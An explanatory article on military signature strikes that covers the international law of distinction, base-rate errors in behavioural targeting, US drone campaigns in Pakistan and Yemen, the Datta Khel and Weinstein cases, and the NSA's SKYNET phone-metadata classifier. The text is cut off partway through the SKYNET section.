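# Target signatures and strikes that meet their criteria but hit civilians

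## What a target signature is and what distinction requires

A target signature is a set of observable features that an armed force treats as showing that it may attack the person or object that has them. Some signatures are visual, like a uniform or a gun mounted on a truck. Others consist of behaviour, such as men loading crates at night outside a known camp, or of data, such as the calls a phone makes or the radar emissions of an air defence battery. The practice is old, since a soldier who fires at an enemy uniform is acting on a signature. Drones and phone surveillance have greatly widened the range of features a force can act on, and many of the newer ones are much less closely connected with fighting than a uniform is.

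A signature strike is an attack on people whom the attacker has picked out by their pattern of behaviour, without knowing who they are. A personality strike is an attack on a named individual whom the attacker has identified beforehand. Both can kill the wrong person. In a personality strike, the attacker may mistake a stranger for the man on the list, or may have listed a man who never belonged there. In a signature strike, the attacker may assign a stranger to the wrong class, and this error is harder to discover afterwards because there is no name to check. The two types can overlap, because a force often locates a named man through a phone it believes he carries, and so uses the phone as his signature.

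Whether a person may lawfully be attacked depends on his legal status, which no sensor can detect. According to a teaching text by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), armies faced each other across clear front lines when states adopted the First Geneva Convention in 1864. Civilians who take part in the fighting became a growing concern for the law only after the Second World War. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Civilians* explains that the law defines civilians as everyone who is not a combatant. The law does not describe what they look like, so an attacker who wants to know whether a man is a civilian has to find out whether he is a combatant.

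### The rules in Additional Protocol I

The main rules are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), usually called Additional Protocol I, which most states have ratified. Article 48, the rule of distinction, requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must consider him one. Article 51(3) protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its objectives are neither civilians nor civilian objects.

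Additional Protocol I governs wars between states, but signature strikes have mostly targeted people whom the attacker took for members of armed groups. *The International Law Framework Regulating the Use of Armed Drones* (Heyns, Akande and colleagues, 2016) explains that distinction and the rule on direct participation also bind states in conflicts with such groups, by both treaty and custom. But the treaties for these conflicts do not define "civilian", and lawyers disagree about who in an armed group loses protection by membership alone. The ICRC holds that only people with a "continuous combat function" do, meaning those whose lasting role is to take a direct part in hostilities. On this view, a group's recruiters, trainers, financiers and propagandists remain civilians unless they also do some of the fighting. Critics reply that this favours armed groups over armies, whose own trainers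 and clerks are lawful targets. Heyns and colleagues accept that there is an imbalance, but they note that soldiers perform a very broad range of functions and that armed groups often have no formal marks of membership, so a loose test of membership is likely to kill more civilians.

Everyone else loses protection from attack only while directly participating in hostilities, which includes preparing for the act and travelling to and from it. Under the ICRC's test, an act must meet three criteria to count as direct participation. It must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects. It must cause that harm directly, which the ICRC takes to mean in one causal step, so making or transporting weapons in general is too remote. And its purpose must be to support one party to the conflict to the detriment of another.

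A camera may show a man digging beside a road at night without showing whether he was burying a bomb or clearing a ditch. A log of his calls to a commander would look the same if he were the commander's cousin or mechanic. Combat function, causal link and purpose depend on what someone does over time and why, which an attacker can only infer. The signature is therefore a measurable proxy for these facts. Heyns and colleagues do not consider strikes on signatures unlawful in themselves, provided that the features bear on the legal tests and give a high degree of confidence that the person meets them. They also consider the duty of verification heavier for drones, because an attacker must use all the information reasonably available and a drone can gather more by watching a place for a long time.

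### Where the United States differs

The United States signed Additional Protocol I but never ratified it. It accepts distinction as customary law, but differs from the Protocol on how to treat people whose status is in doubt and on how long civilians who take part in hostilities lose their protection. Under the Protocol, they lose it only "for such time as" they take a direct part. The United States and Israel have both argued that this time limit does not reflect custom, and that a civilian who participates continuously remains a target between acts. Israel's Supreme Court rejected the argument about custom in 2006.

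The United States has changed its position on how to treat people and objects whose status is in doubt. From 2015, the Pentagon maintained in its *Law of War Manual*, the legal guide for its forces, that under customary law "no presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects". It argued that a presumption would demand more certainty than combat allows, and that enemy fighters would exploit it by mixing with civilians. In July 2023 the Pentagon reversed this position and revised the manual to require commanders to presume that a person or object is protected unless the information available at the time indicates a military objective. Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's General Counsel, announced the change in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, along with a new section on feasible steps to verify targets. She added that the law leaves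 commanders free to act quickly on good-faith assessments.

Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at West Point, criticised the revision in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) as broader than the Protocol. The diplomats who drafted Article 50(1) deliberately replaced "presumed" with "considered", partly so that ordinary soldiers could follow the rule, and the article applies only where there is doubt. Some parties to the Protocol read even that condition narrowly, and Britain applies the rule only to "substantial doubt". Nasu and Watts regard the rule's standing in customary law as unsettled, which matters here because the treaties on conflicts with armed groups contain no such rule. They also note that the Protocol's parallel presumption for objects covers only those normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, and not means of transport. That presumption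 therefore doesn't apply when an attacker is in doubt about a car or a boat, though Article 50(1) still covers the people on board.

None of these texts specifies how much information is enough. A companion post, *2023 DoD Manual Revision – What's In a Presumption?*, mainly objects that a presumption means little until someone states what rebuts it, and that the Manual requires only good faith. According to a commentary in Lawfare, no authority claims that any doubt at all forbids an attack, but some levels of doubt above the merely speculative ought to rule out a decision in good faith. For signature strikes, this gap seems to matter more than the choice between "presumed" and "considered". A commander who has only a match must decide, without a stated threshold, whether it removes the doubt.

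### How a strike can meet its criteria and kill a civilian

Sometimes the criterion itself includes civilians. If a commander authorises attacks on every man of fighting age in a certain district, farmers and teachers will meet the criterion. Better cameras would not help, because the existing ones already show accurately that these men meet it. The fault lies with whoever wrote or approved the criterion, and it recurs in every strike that uses the criterion.

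In other cases the criterion is lawful but the evidence that someone meets it is weak. The ICRC would accept "members of the group who carry out attacks" as a criterion, but an attacker may conclude that a man meets it from a single informant's tip or one phone call, without using the available hours of surveillance that could have settled the point. Any breach then concerns doubt and verification, even if the written rules look impeccable, and an investigator has to look at what the attackers knew, what they could have found out and how long they had.

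A civilian can also die through a reasonable mistake, without any breach of the rules, when the criterion was lawful, the evidence was strong, and the attackers checked what they could. The law judges the decision on the information available to the commander at the time. The Cipher Brief's *This Is What Happens When the Basic Rules of War Are Ignored*, on an Israeli strike after which the army relieved and reprimanded several of those involved, distinguishes deliberate attacks on civilians and reckless judgments about the target from errors that other commanders might have made in the same circumstances. Only the last are reasonable mistakes, and an official statement that calls a strike a mistake does not show that it was a reasonable one. The law article *Mistakes in War* (2024) argues that some unreasonable mistakes are also crimes.

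Facts about the dead do not distinguish these cases. To tell them apart, an outsider needs the criteria, the intelligence and the record of checks, which armed forces rarely release. This is one reason to take seriously the argument in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* (Trumbull, 2026) that the law is not suited to giving the public the clarity it wants immediately after such an attack. Bystanders who die next to a correctly identified fighter raise another issue, proportionality. The attack is unlawful if the attacker should have expected civilian losses that were excessive in relation to the military advantage.

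### How often a match is right

Three measures describe how well a signature works. The false alarm rate is the share of non-targets it flags. The miss rate is the share of targets it fails to flag. Precision is the share of flagged people who are targets. A commander assessing a match needs to know the precision, but tests usually measure the other two because testers start with people whose status they already know.

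Precision follows from the two rates once the share of real targets in the population is known. With p for that share, m for the miss rate and f for the false alarm rate:

precision = (1 − m) × p ÷ [(1 − m) × p + f × (1 − p)]

The top line is the share of the population that the signature correctly flags as targets, and the bottom line is the share that it flags, correctly or not.

In a hypothetical district with 10,000 men, of whom 100 are fighters, a signature that matches 80% of the fighters and 5% of everyone else has a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 5%.

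| | Signature matches | No match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Other men | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The signature flags 575 men, of whom 80 are fighters, so its precision is 14% and about six of every seven men it flags are not fighters. An official could still truthfully call it 95% accurate, because it classifies almost 95% of the 10,000 men correctly.

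Precision is low because fighters are rare, and 5% of the 9,900 other men is far more than 80% of the 100 fighters. If half of the men were fighters, the same signature would have a precision of 94%, so a pattern that works well at a front line can fail badly in a market town. With only 100 fighters, catching every one would raise precision only to 17%. To reach 90% with the original hit rate, the signature would have to flag fewer than one in a thousand of the other men.

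Requiring a man to match a second signature can greatly improve precision if the two signatures' errors are independent. In that case, if the second signature has the same two rates as the first, about 64 fighters and 25 other men match both, and precision is 72%. In practice the errors are likely to overlap. A shopkeeper who sells to fighters turns up near them, receives calls from them and has their trucks outside his door, so his trade alone produces three matches.

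In the example, a match raises the chance that a man is a fighter from 1% to 14%. He is still far more likely to be a civilian, so it is hard to see how a match alone could remove doubt under Article 50(1). The match may be a good reason to look more closely, and the lawfulness of the strike then depends on the verification between match and attack. That step may become shorter if United States forces adopt the systems that their revised targeting doctrine foresees. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes these as systems in which AI starts actions and humans monitor them. Real cases are also less certain than the example, because nobody has a census of fighters. If the district held 50 fighters instead of 100, only about 7% of matches would be fighters, and the list of matches would not show the difference.

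### Optimising a proxy

Optimising a proxy means adjusting a rule to do as well as possible on a measurable stand-in, in the expectation that the real aim will follow. This works while the two go together, but becomes less reliable the harder the proxy is optimised. If a headquarters judges its analysts by the number of targets they produce, they can lower the threshold, the score above which they treat a person as a target, until the signature matches 95% of the fighters in the example and 15% of the other men. Matches rise from 575 to 1,580, but only 15 of the thousand or so additional matches are fighters, and precision falls to 6%. Fighters also adapt. Once they learn that certain phone habits lead to missile strikes, they change those habits, while civilians, who do not know that the signature exists, go on matching it. If the share of fighters who match drops from 80% to 40%, precision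 in the original example halves to about 7%, although the rule is the same and the number of matches has barely changed.

Honest counting after each strike would expose the drift, but *The Long-Term International Law Implications of Targeted Killing Practices* (Heyns and Knuckey, 2013) cites anonymous American officials who told the *New York Times* that the government generally counted adult men as combatants if they died in a strike zone. If that account is right, the proxy was also used to judge its own results. A strike on a group of men would be recorded as a success whoever they were, and no one could have worked out the false alarm rate from that record.

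## Signature strikes in Pakistan and Yemen

The CIA reportedly carried out its first targeted killing by drone in February 2002, when it fired on three men near Zhawar Kili, a former mujahedeen base in Afghanistan. According to *Living Under Drones*, a 2012 report by human rights clinics at the Stanford and NYU law schools, the agency may have mistaken one of the men for Osama bin Laden, partly because he was tall. A Pentagon spokeswoman said afterwards that the target was appropriate but that the government did not yet know who it was. Later reports suggested that the three were local civilians collecting scrap metal.

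For the next five years the Bush administration seems to have mainly targeted named men. In November 2002 a drone killed six people in a car in Yemen, among them Qaed Sinan al-Harithi, whom the United States suspected of helping to plan the bombing of the warship USS Cole. In June 2004 a missile killed Nek Muhammad, a Pakistani Taliban commander, in what was probably the first American drone strike in Pakistan. The strike hit the Federally Administered Tribal Areas (FATA), the region on the Afghan border where many Taliban fighters had taken refuge after the American invasion of Afghanistan.

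According to Common Dreams' *CIA's Push for Drone War Driven by Internal Needs* (2011), which draws on a book by the *New York Times* reporter David Sanger, CIA director Michael Hayden began lobbying President George W. Bush in 2007 for permission to attack houses and cars merely because behaviour there matched a "pattern of life" associated with al-Qaeda or similar groups. Bush first eased the restrictions in January 2008 but left most of them in place.

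An analyst needs long observation to establish a pattern of life. Geographical Imaginations' *Targeted killings and signature strikes* (2012) describes combining continuous drone video with software that separates out individuals' movements and contacts. Phone records could serve the same purpose, as in the National Security Agency's SKYNET project.

The campaign grew quickly under President Obama. The United States carried out 45 or 52 strikes in Pakistan under Bush, depending on the count, and 292 in Obama's first three and a half years. Reuters' *CIA drones to hit more targets in Pakistan* (2010) reported that officials confirmed in May 2010 that the CIA had approval to attack low-level fighters whose identities it might not know. Former intelligence officials acknowledged the same month that the agency had little information about the people it killed in many, and perhaps most, of its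 strikes, according to Common Dreams' *US to Expand Pakistan Drone Strikes* (2010). In 2016 Obama admitted that the legal and command structures around the programme had been "under-developed" in his first couple of years in office. The campaign group Reprieve has used this remark against his earlier assurance that he kept the programme on a tight leash.

### The reported signatures

The Obama administration kept its signatures secret, so outsiders know them only from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* collected the officials' descriptions. One of the earliest, from February 2008, was of vehicle convoys that looked like those of al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run. Officials also mentioned training camps, suspicious compounds in areas under militant control, and people transporting weapons.

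Some descriptions were much looser. Several officials told the *New York Times* in 2012 that people in an area of known terrorist activity, or in the company of a senior al-Qaeda operative, are "probably up to no good". The paper also reported a joke inside the administration that when the CIA saw "three guys doing jumping jacks" it thought it had found a training camp. Unlike travelling in a weapons convoy, living in an area of known terrorist activity has almost no direct connection with fighting, and a signature based on it would match most of the men in North Waziristan, the part of FATA where many of the strikes took place.

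As far as outsiders can tell, the government checked named targets much more carefully than signatures. In the Pentagon's process before May 2012, more than 100 officials met by video conference, looked at slides about each suspect and argued over whether to list him. A name could come up five or six times before they accepted it, and the president then had to approve it. Stanford/NYU could not establish whether a comparable process existed for signature strikes. It is hard to see how one would work, since there is no name to discuss. Officials can debate a signature when they approve it, but each strike after that depends on how someone reads a video feed.

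The administration tightened the rules in 2011. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. put new restrictions on CIA drone strikes in Pakistan* (2011) reported that the changes mainly affected signature strikes. Dennis Blair, whom Obama had removed as director of national intelligence the year before, argued that there was little point in killing foot soldiers, whom the militants could easily replace, if doing so caused public outrage in Pakistan.

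### Yemen

In Yemen the CIA and the military's Joint Special Operations Command ran parallel campaigns, at first against a short list of leaders of al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula. In 2011 both asked for authority to conduct signature strikes. Entous, Gorman and Barnes (2012) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that the White House refused, partly because officials feared that Yemeni intelligence sources would manipulate the United States into killing men who did not directly threaten it.

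In April 2012 the White House partly gave way. Officials said that al-Qaeda's gains in southern Yemen threatened to create a safe haven for attacks on the West, and that better intelligence had reduced the risk to civilians. The two agencies could now attack people whose names they did not know, if they first determined that the targets were plotting against American or Western interests or that their activities were significant enough to treat them as high-value targets. The agencies still could not attack groups of foot soldiers fighting the Yemeni government. One defence official called the result "signature lite". Another official said that the agencies needed neither a name nor a thick dossier, but did have to "know the activities this person has been engaged in".

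Strikes were already becoming more frequent. There had been at least nine in under four months, about as many as in all of 2011, according to Common Dreams' *Obama Approves Expanded Drone War Yemen* (2012).

A high-ranking Yemeni intelligence official told Entous and colleagues that "every Yemeni is armed" and asked how the Americans could tell suspected militants from everybody else. Where nearly every man carries a rifle, the false alarm rate for rifles is so high that an analyst learns almost nothing from seeing one. Senator John McCain put a similar question to John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, in a letter about both Yemen and Pakistan. McCain had received no answer when Common Dreams' *Drone War Doctrine We Still Know Nothing About* (2013) appeared.

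### The government's case

The Obama administration defended drone strikes in public without discussing signatures. Its legal argument, described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How the Obama Administration Justifies Targeted Killings*, was that the rules on targeting do not depend on the type of weapon, that advanced technology improves intelligence and spares civilians, and that a state in an armed conflict owes its targets no legal process. Brennan compared drones to laser surgery in an April 2012 speech. According to Mother Jones' *What Obama's Counterterrorism Chief Won't Say About Drone Strikes* (2012), he mentioned "rigorous standards" for choosing targets but declined to explain how they could apply to people the government had not identified. This kind of precision means that the missile hits the spot the operator chose, which does not help if the operator chose the wrong people.

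A better argument for signature strikes is that soldiers in war don't need to know the names of the enemies they shoot. If the United States is at war with al-Qaeda and its allies, as the government maintained, members of their armed forces are lawful targets whether or not anyone knows their names, and a rule requiring names would make the rank and file immune from attack. Jeffrey Addicott, a law professor who runs a centre on terrorism, thought the CIA also wanted to demoralise these fighters by making it dangerous to go to a training camp.

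Officials also said the strikes worked. One claimed in 2011 that signature strikes had killed twice as many "wanted terrorists" as personality strikes. But critics believe the great majority of strikes were signature strikes. If there were four of them for every strike on a named man, for example, each would have killed half as many wanted terrorists on average. Peter Bergen, a journalist who tracked the campaign, told the Senate that about a third of strikes in Pakistan under Bush had killed a militant leader, compared with less than 13% under Obama. These percentages don't show how many of the other dead were civilians, because ordinary fighters may be lawful targets too.

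It is hard to establish whether the campaign weakened the militants. International Crisis Group's *Drones Myths and Reality in Pakistan* describes the loss of experienced commanders as a hard blow to them, and suggests that signature strikes in particular might be alienating local people. It also warns that residents chose their words carefully for fear of retaliation from the militants or the army.

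### Heller's two tests

The fullest legal analysis of signature strikes is Kevin Jon Heller's *One Hell of a Killing Machine* (2013). Heller begins by separating whether a government may fire a missile into another state's territory from whether it may kill the person the missile hits, two questions he thought the United States had confused. Self-defence may justify the strike to the other state, but the person killed has his own right to life. The government must also justify killing him, either under the law of armed conflict or, outside an armed conflict, under human rights law, which is much stricter.

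Where the law of armed conflict applies, Heller considers a signature strike lawful only if it passes two tests. The signature must be legally adequate, meaning that anyone who really shows the behaviour is a lawful target, and the evidence must be adequate to show that the person targeted was behaving that way. In a lecture summarised by UCLA International Institute (2013), he applied these tests to several of the 14 or more signatures that had come to light.

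Heller accepted strikes on people transporting weapons and on known al-Qaeda compounds, but not on a man just because he is armed. He held that an attacker may hit a compound whose main use is civilian only while someone is using it for military purposes. He is more permissive about weapons transport than the ICRC, which generally considers it too remote from the fighting to make someone a target.

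He thinks three signatures can never justify an attack: being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity, consorting with known militants, and travelling with other armed men by truck through an area under al-Qaeda's control. According to the summary of the lecture, this is because of a lack of evidence, but the problem seems to lie in the signatures themselves, since many civilians meet them. A militant's brother meets the second, as does any elder who has to negotiate with the militant. In places where most men carry guns, a truck full of armed men may be going to a wedding.

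Whether "facilitating terrorist activity" is an adequate signature depends on what the facilitator does. Guiding an armed group, supplying ammunition during hostilities or gathering military intelligence in enemy territory would make him a lawful target, but recruiting, fundraising, producing propaganda, or giving fighters food and lodging would not. An analyst who sees militants sometimes sleeping at a house therefore cannot tell from the visits alone whether the owner has lost his protection from attack.

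Heller also doubted that the United States often had the evidence that even a lawful signature requires. An agency has to follow someone over time to establish that he belongs to an armed group, and it usually needs intercepted communications and informants. But signature strikes mostly killed low-ranking and middle-ranking men, and agencies were unlikely to spend that much effort on them. He also thought intercepts and informants were scarce in the parts of Pakistan and Yemen where the strikes took place. American officials said the opposite about Yemen, and outsiders can't settle the disagreement because the evidence is secret. Known mistakes show that the evidence sometimes failed, but not how often.

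He concluded that most of the signature strikes that the law of armed conflict permits would still be unlawful under human rights law. In Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes*, he wrote that some of the unlawful strikes might amount to crimes against humanity.

The replies were milder than Heller had predicted. Wittes (2012), in *Kevin Jon Heller on the Legality of Signature Strikes*, observed from the more hawkish side of the debate that Heller had not rejected the practice categorically. One reader of the draft questioned his view that a single accidental death makes a strike unlawful under human rights law, since a police officer's good-faith mistake is not necessarily unlawful. Another, the law professor Lesley Wexler, suggested that he identify which rules in his argument the United States accepts as binding. Wexler's objection matters most for the human rights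 argument, because the government held that the law of armed conflict governed all its signature strikes. It does much less to defend the three signatures that Heller rules out, since the United States accepts the principle of distinction as customary law.

### Counting the dead

In May 2012, the *New York Times* first reported, citing several administration officials, that military-age men in a strike zone were counted as combatants unless explicit intelligence proved after their deaths that they were innocent. Heller, in *Signature Strikes* on Opinio Juris, compared this with a demand by William Calley, the lieutenant whose orders led to the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, for proof that the villagers there were not all Viet Cong.

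One of Heller's readers objected that assessing the damage after a strike is separate from deciding beforehand whom to attack, and that military lawyers apply the legal tests at the earlier stage. Another advised caution because the only evidence was a reporter's account of what unnamed people understood the rule to be. Heller replied that until the government disavowed its officials and explained its actual position, the public could take them at their word. The first objection is fair, since a bad count does not make a strike unlawful. But whoever decides on later strikes will look at earlier results, and the rule distorts those results in only one direction.

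Suppose a missile kills ten men, two of whom are fighters. Under the rule all ten count as combatants, so the signature appears to have a precision of 100% when its true precision is 20%. Correcting the record would require explicit intelligence about each of the other eight. The CIA's information about them consists largely of the video that led it to take them for militants. The men's families know who they were, but for years the United States would neither confirm nor deny that the programme existed, so the families had nowhere to send proof. Women and children would still count as civilians, so the error is greatest where only men have gathered.

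A president who asked whether the programme was killing civilians would therefore get a reassuring answer, unless he also asked how it counted them.

The error could also spread to public statistics. The New America Foundation, a Washington think tank, compiled its database from press reports, many of which relied on anonymous officials for the number of "militants" killed. It found no civilian deaths in Pakistan in the first 27 strikes of 2012, but Stanford/NYU found that reputable news organisations had reported possible civilian deaths in six of them. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom that added its own field research to press reports, estimated three to 24 civilian deaths for the same period and 482 to 849 since 2004, though its figures also depend on contested reports. The Columbia Human Rights Clinic examined the trackers' data for 2011 and found all such estimates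 useful, but warned that they reflect the biases of the news stories they are based on.

### Datta Khel, 17 March 2011

On 17 March 2011, a group of men held a jirga, or community council, at a bus depot in Datta Khel, a town in North Waziristan, to settle a dispute over a chromite mine. Those present included 35 maliks (tribal leaders appointed by the government), officials, and members of the khassadars, a locally recruited auxiliary police force. About four men from a local Taliban group also came, because nobody could settle the dispute without them. The maliks had notified the local military post ten days earlier. People at the meeting later told researchers from Stanford and NYU that they had felt safe from the drones overhead because they believed the drones were used against terrorists and people working against the government.

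The men sat in two large circles about 12 feet apart. At about 10.45 a missile hit the centre of one circle and killed everyone in it except Ahmed Jan. The blast threw him some distance and knocked him unconscious. Several more missiles followed, and at least one hit the other circle. A survivor said that flying pieces of rock had killed many of the victims.

American officials insisted that all the dead were militants. One told the *New York Times*, "These people weren't gathering for a bake sale." Airwars, which records civilian harm, has collected the conflicting counts, including those of the Associated Press, which sent reporters to the area, and the Pakistani newspaper *Express Tribune*.

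| Who gave the count | Number killed | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| US officials, from video of the site | About half the villagers' figure | All militants |
| Taliban sources, in the *Express Tribune* | 26 | 12 Taliban members |
| Internal record of the Pakistani authorities | Up to 41 | Feared to be all local tribesmen |
| Villagers, to the Associated Press | 42 | Mostly civilians, about four Taliban |

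The highest estimate on Airwars' page is 50. Forensic Architecture's *Drone Strikes on a Jirga in Datta Khel* (2013), a reconstruction from witness statements and satellite images, gives at least 43 dead, all civilians. Stanford/NYU counts 42 dead and 14 injured, a total of 56 people, but its witnesses recalled a meeting of about 40, so either more men attended or the missiles also hit bystanders.

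Still, a total of just over 40 seems much more likely than the American figure. A villager counted 42 caskets at the funeral, various sources have named 33 of the victims, and the Pakistani authorities did not write their internal record for publication. The number of Taliban among the dead is less certain, but no source outside the American government claims that most of them were Taliban.

The United States has never said which signature it used or formally confirmed that this was a signature strike, though the official account suggests it was. In a statement that Airwars reproduces, an American official said that the group was large and heavily armed, that some of its members had clear links to al-Qaeda, and that all of them had behaved like militants linked to it. By this account, only some of the men had known links, and the rest were judged by their behaviour. From the air, a jirga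 that includes khassadars and a few Taliban would also look like a gathering of armed men in a militant area with known militants among them, which combines the features Heller rejects.

More surveillance might have helped. According to Forensic Architecture, the meeting had begun the previous day and must have been visible to the drones over Datta Khel. If so, the operators had a day to find out what it was, and the Pakistani army could have told them. According to HuffPost's *Drone 'Signature Strike' Witness Responds To Obama Speech*, the message that the elders gave the local commander apparently never reached the Americans, or they ignored it. The American ambassador reportedly tried to stop the strike, but the CIA's director overruled him. The strike was also reportedly retaliation for Pakistan's detention of Raymond Davis, a CIA contractor who had killed two men in Lahore and had left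 prison the day before the strike. The claim about retaliation, which would make the signature a pretext if true, comes from a single unnamed official.

The presence of some Taliban does not settle whether the strike was lawful. Brigadier Abdullah Dogar, Pakistan's commander in Waziristan at the time, conceded that one or two might have attended, but asked whether that justified killing 42 mostly innocent people. If the attackers had recognised the other men as civilians, the law would have required them to weigh those deaths against the military value of killing a handful of fighters. They avoided that comparison by treating everyone as a militant.

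Pakistan's president, prime minister and army chief all condemned the strike, and the Pakistani government offered families about $3,200 each. Most told Stanford/NYU researchers that they had refused the money. Witnesses swore affidavits for a case in the High Court in London. Noor Khan, whose father Malik Daud Khan had chaired the jirga, petitioned the Peshawar High Court against the Pakistani state and its foreign and defence ministries, but not the CIA. No one in the United States is known to have been punished.

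### Near certainty and the hostages

Obama announced stricter rules in a May 2013 speech and set them out in a directive known as the presidential policy guidance. According to a 2015 *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by the national security blog emptywheel, the conditions included an imminent threat and "near-certainty" that the strike would kill or injure no civilians. The second condition is stricter than the rule of proportionality, which allows some civilian losses. The directive also contained language meant to curb signature strikes and eventually end them. In 2025, officials again used the language of signatures for strikes on suspected drug boats.

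According to the same report, Obama had exempted Pakistan. Officials had already told the *New York Times* in 2013 that signature strikes would continue there. It is therefore unclear how much of the directive bound the CIA in Pakistan. In the one case the government has described in any detail, however, officials said they had believed no civilians were present.

In January 2015 a US strike on an al-Qaeda compound near the Afghan-Pakistani border killed Warren Weinstein, an American aid contractor whom al-Qaeda had abducted in 2011, and Giovanni Lo Porto, an Italian aid worker kidnapped in 2012. Obama (2015), in *Remarks on the Deaths of Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto*, said that "hundreds of hours of surveillance" and other intelligence had led the government to believe that this was an al-Qaeda compound, that no civilians were present and that capture was impossible. The initial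 assessment was that the operation had fully complied with the guidelines for such operations.

The attackers' belief about al-Qaeda was apparently correct, although they did not know who was inside the compound. The strike also killed Ahmed Farouq, an American al-Qaeda leader. According to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary*, the government had not specifically targeted him and had no information that he was there. The same was true of Adam Gadahn, another American member of al-Qaeda, who probably died in a separate strike that month. Under Heller's classification, the signature was lawful, and the evidence for it was good.

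Surveillance is much worse at showing that no civilians are present. Fighters come and go, and a camera that watches for long enough will see them. A prisoner whom his guards keep indoors looks the same from the air as an empty room. How much an analyst learns from seeing no captive depends on the chance that he would have seen one. With h for the chance, before any surveillance, that a compound holds a captive, and d for the chance that surveillance would reveal him, the chance that one is there after the drone has seen nobody is

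h × (1 − d) ÷ [h × (1 − d) + (1 − h)]

Suppose one al-Qaeda compound in 20 holds a captive. If surveillance would reveal nine captives in ten, seeing none lowers the chance that one is there from 5% to about 0.5%, which might count as near certainty that no captive is present. If it would reveal only one in ten, the chance falls only to about 4.5%. More hours of surveillance make little difference when the captive never goes outside. These numbers are invented, but the government could have foreseen the problem, since it knew that al-Qaeda was holding Weinstein and had spent years looking for him. Obama said afterwards that al-Qaeda had been hiding the two men in the compound.

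The error probably came to light because people were looking for the two hostages by name. Under the reported counting rule, Lo Porto, an adult man in a strike zone, would have been counted as a combatant until someone proved otherwise. Intelligence agencies examined the case and concluded with high confidence that the strike had killed both men. As far as is known, no similar search followed the deaths of unidentified men in Waziristan.

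In April 2015 Obama apologised to the families and took "full responsibility" for the operation. He declassified it so that they could learn the truth, and ordered a review. The White House promised that the review would be independent, but said the same day that the operation had been lawful and consistent with its policies. As with Datta Khel, no one is known to have been punished.

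## SKYNET: finding couriers from phone records

The United States has never published how often its signatures were wrong, but leaked slides include the results of its designers' own test of one method for picking people out. In June 2012 analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, presented SKYNET, a programme for finding al-Qaeda couriers in phone records from Pakistan. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, passed the slides to journalists, and The Intercept, an American news site, published them in May 2015.

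The NSA's *SKYNET* (2012) is a 20-slide presentation of headings, charts and short notes. It describes work in progress and leaves out much that a scientific paper would have to include, but it gives false alarm rates, a miss rate and the population size, which is more than the government has released about any other signature.

### What the analysts searched for

Couriers mattered because al-Qaeda's leaders sent messages by hand. A year earlier the CIA had found Osama bin Laden by tracking one of his couriers, partly through the man's calling patterns. The NSA analysts had "a handful of courier selectors" (phone numbers and SIM identities they believed couriers used) and wanted to find others that "behave similarly".

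Intelligence agencies often look for suspects by call chaining, which starts from a known phone and follows its calls outwards. The SKYNET analysts instead looked for "different people using phones in similar ways", so a phone could score highly without any contact with a known suspect. That would help find a careful courier who never called anyone on a watch list. But a high score was evidence only of how a person lived, not of a link to al-Qaeda.

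The NSA searched all the selectors it had seen in Pakistan but never outside Pakistan and Afghanistan, about 55 million. The search used metadata, such as the time and place of a call and the numbers involved, but not what the callers said. According to a second slide deck from 2012, the metadata came from the major Pakistani phone companies, though the deck has no information on how the NSA got it.

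From these records the analysts computed 80 features for each selector, covering its daily routine, social network and travel. They included the average number of calls it received per day and the number of different phone cells it had used. By the latter measure, the couriers travelled more often than typical Pakistani users. The second deck, which The Intercept also published, describes SKYNET as a research effort by five NSA organisations, with MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard as partners. Its examples of what analysts could ask include who had gone from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, and whom they called on arrival. It also lists suspicious habits, including swapping SIM cards or handsets too often, only receiving calls, visiting airports and making overnight trips.

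A travelling salesman or a lorry driver would share several of these habits, so the analysts needed combinations of features that distinguished couriers from such people. They first grouped selectors by overall similarity across the 80 features and found that the al-Qaeda phones "mostly" stayed together, with some ordinary users among them.

### Testing on seven phones

The analysts had seven pairs of identifiers, each a phone number and a SIM identity, from colleagues who attributed them to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leadership. To test a model, the analysts set one pair aside, built the model from the other six, and checked how the excluded pair scored against a random sample of Pakistani selectors. They repeated this for each of the seven pairs. This is called cross-validation, and it is a standard way to make use of a very small sample.

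The analysts assumed that nobody in the random sample was a courier, so they counted every sampled phone above the threshold as a false alarm. This assumption hardly affects the result, because even if Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, a random sample of 100,000 out of 55 million selectors would contain about two.

The analysts' first model was a centroid, the average of the known couriers' features. A phone scored highly if it was close to that average. Earlier experiments had found an equal error rate (where the false alarm rate equals the miss rate) of between 10% and 20%. But the model did much worse once the analysts restricted the comparison to phones that had been seen in Pakistan and nowhere else except Afghanistan, and that did not belong to the NSA's own side. Presumably the earlier comparison group had included people who were easier to tell apart from a Pakistani courier. With all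 80 features, the centroid now flagged 20% of ordinary phones at the threshold where it found half of the couriers. With only outgoing-call features it flagged 43%, while picking phones at random would have flagged 50% to find the same share of couriers.

An average describes a varied group poorly and uses no data on ordinary people, so the analysts turned to a random forest, which learns from both couriers and non-couriers. A random forest consists of many decision trees, each built from a different random part of the data. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether a phone used more than a certain number of cells in a week. A phone's score is the share of trees that classify it as a courier's.

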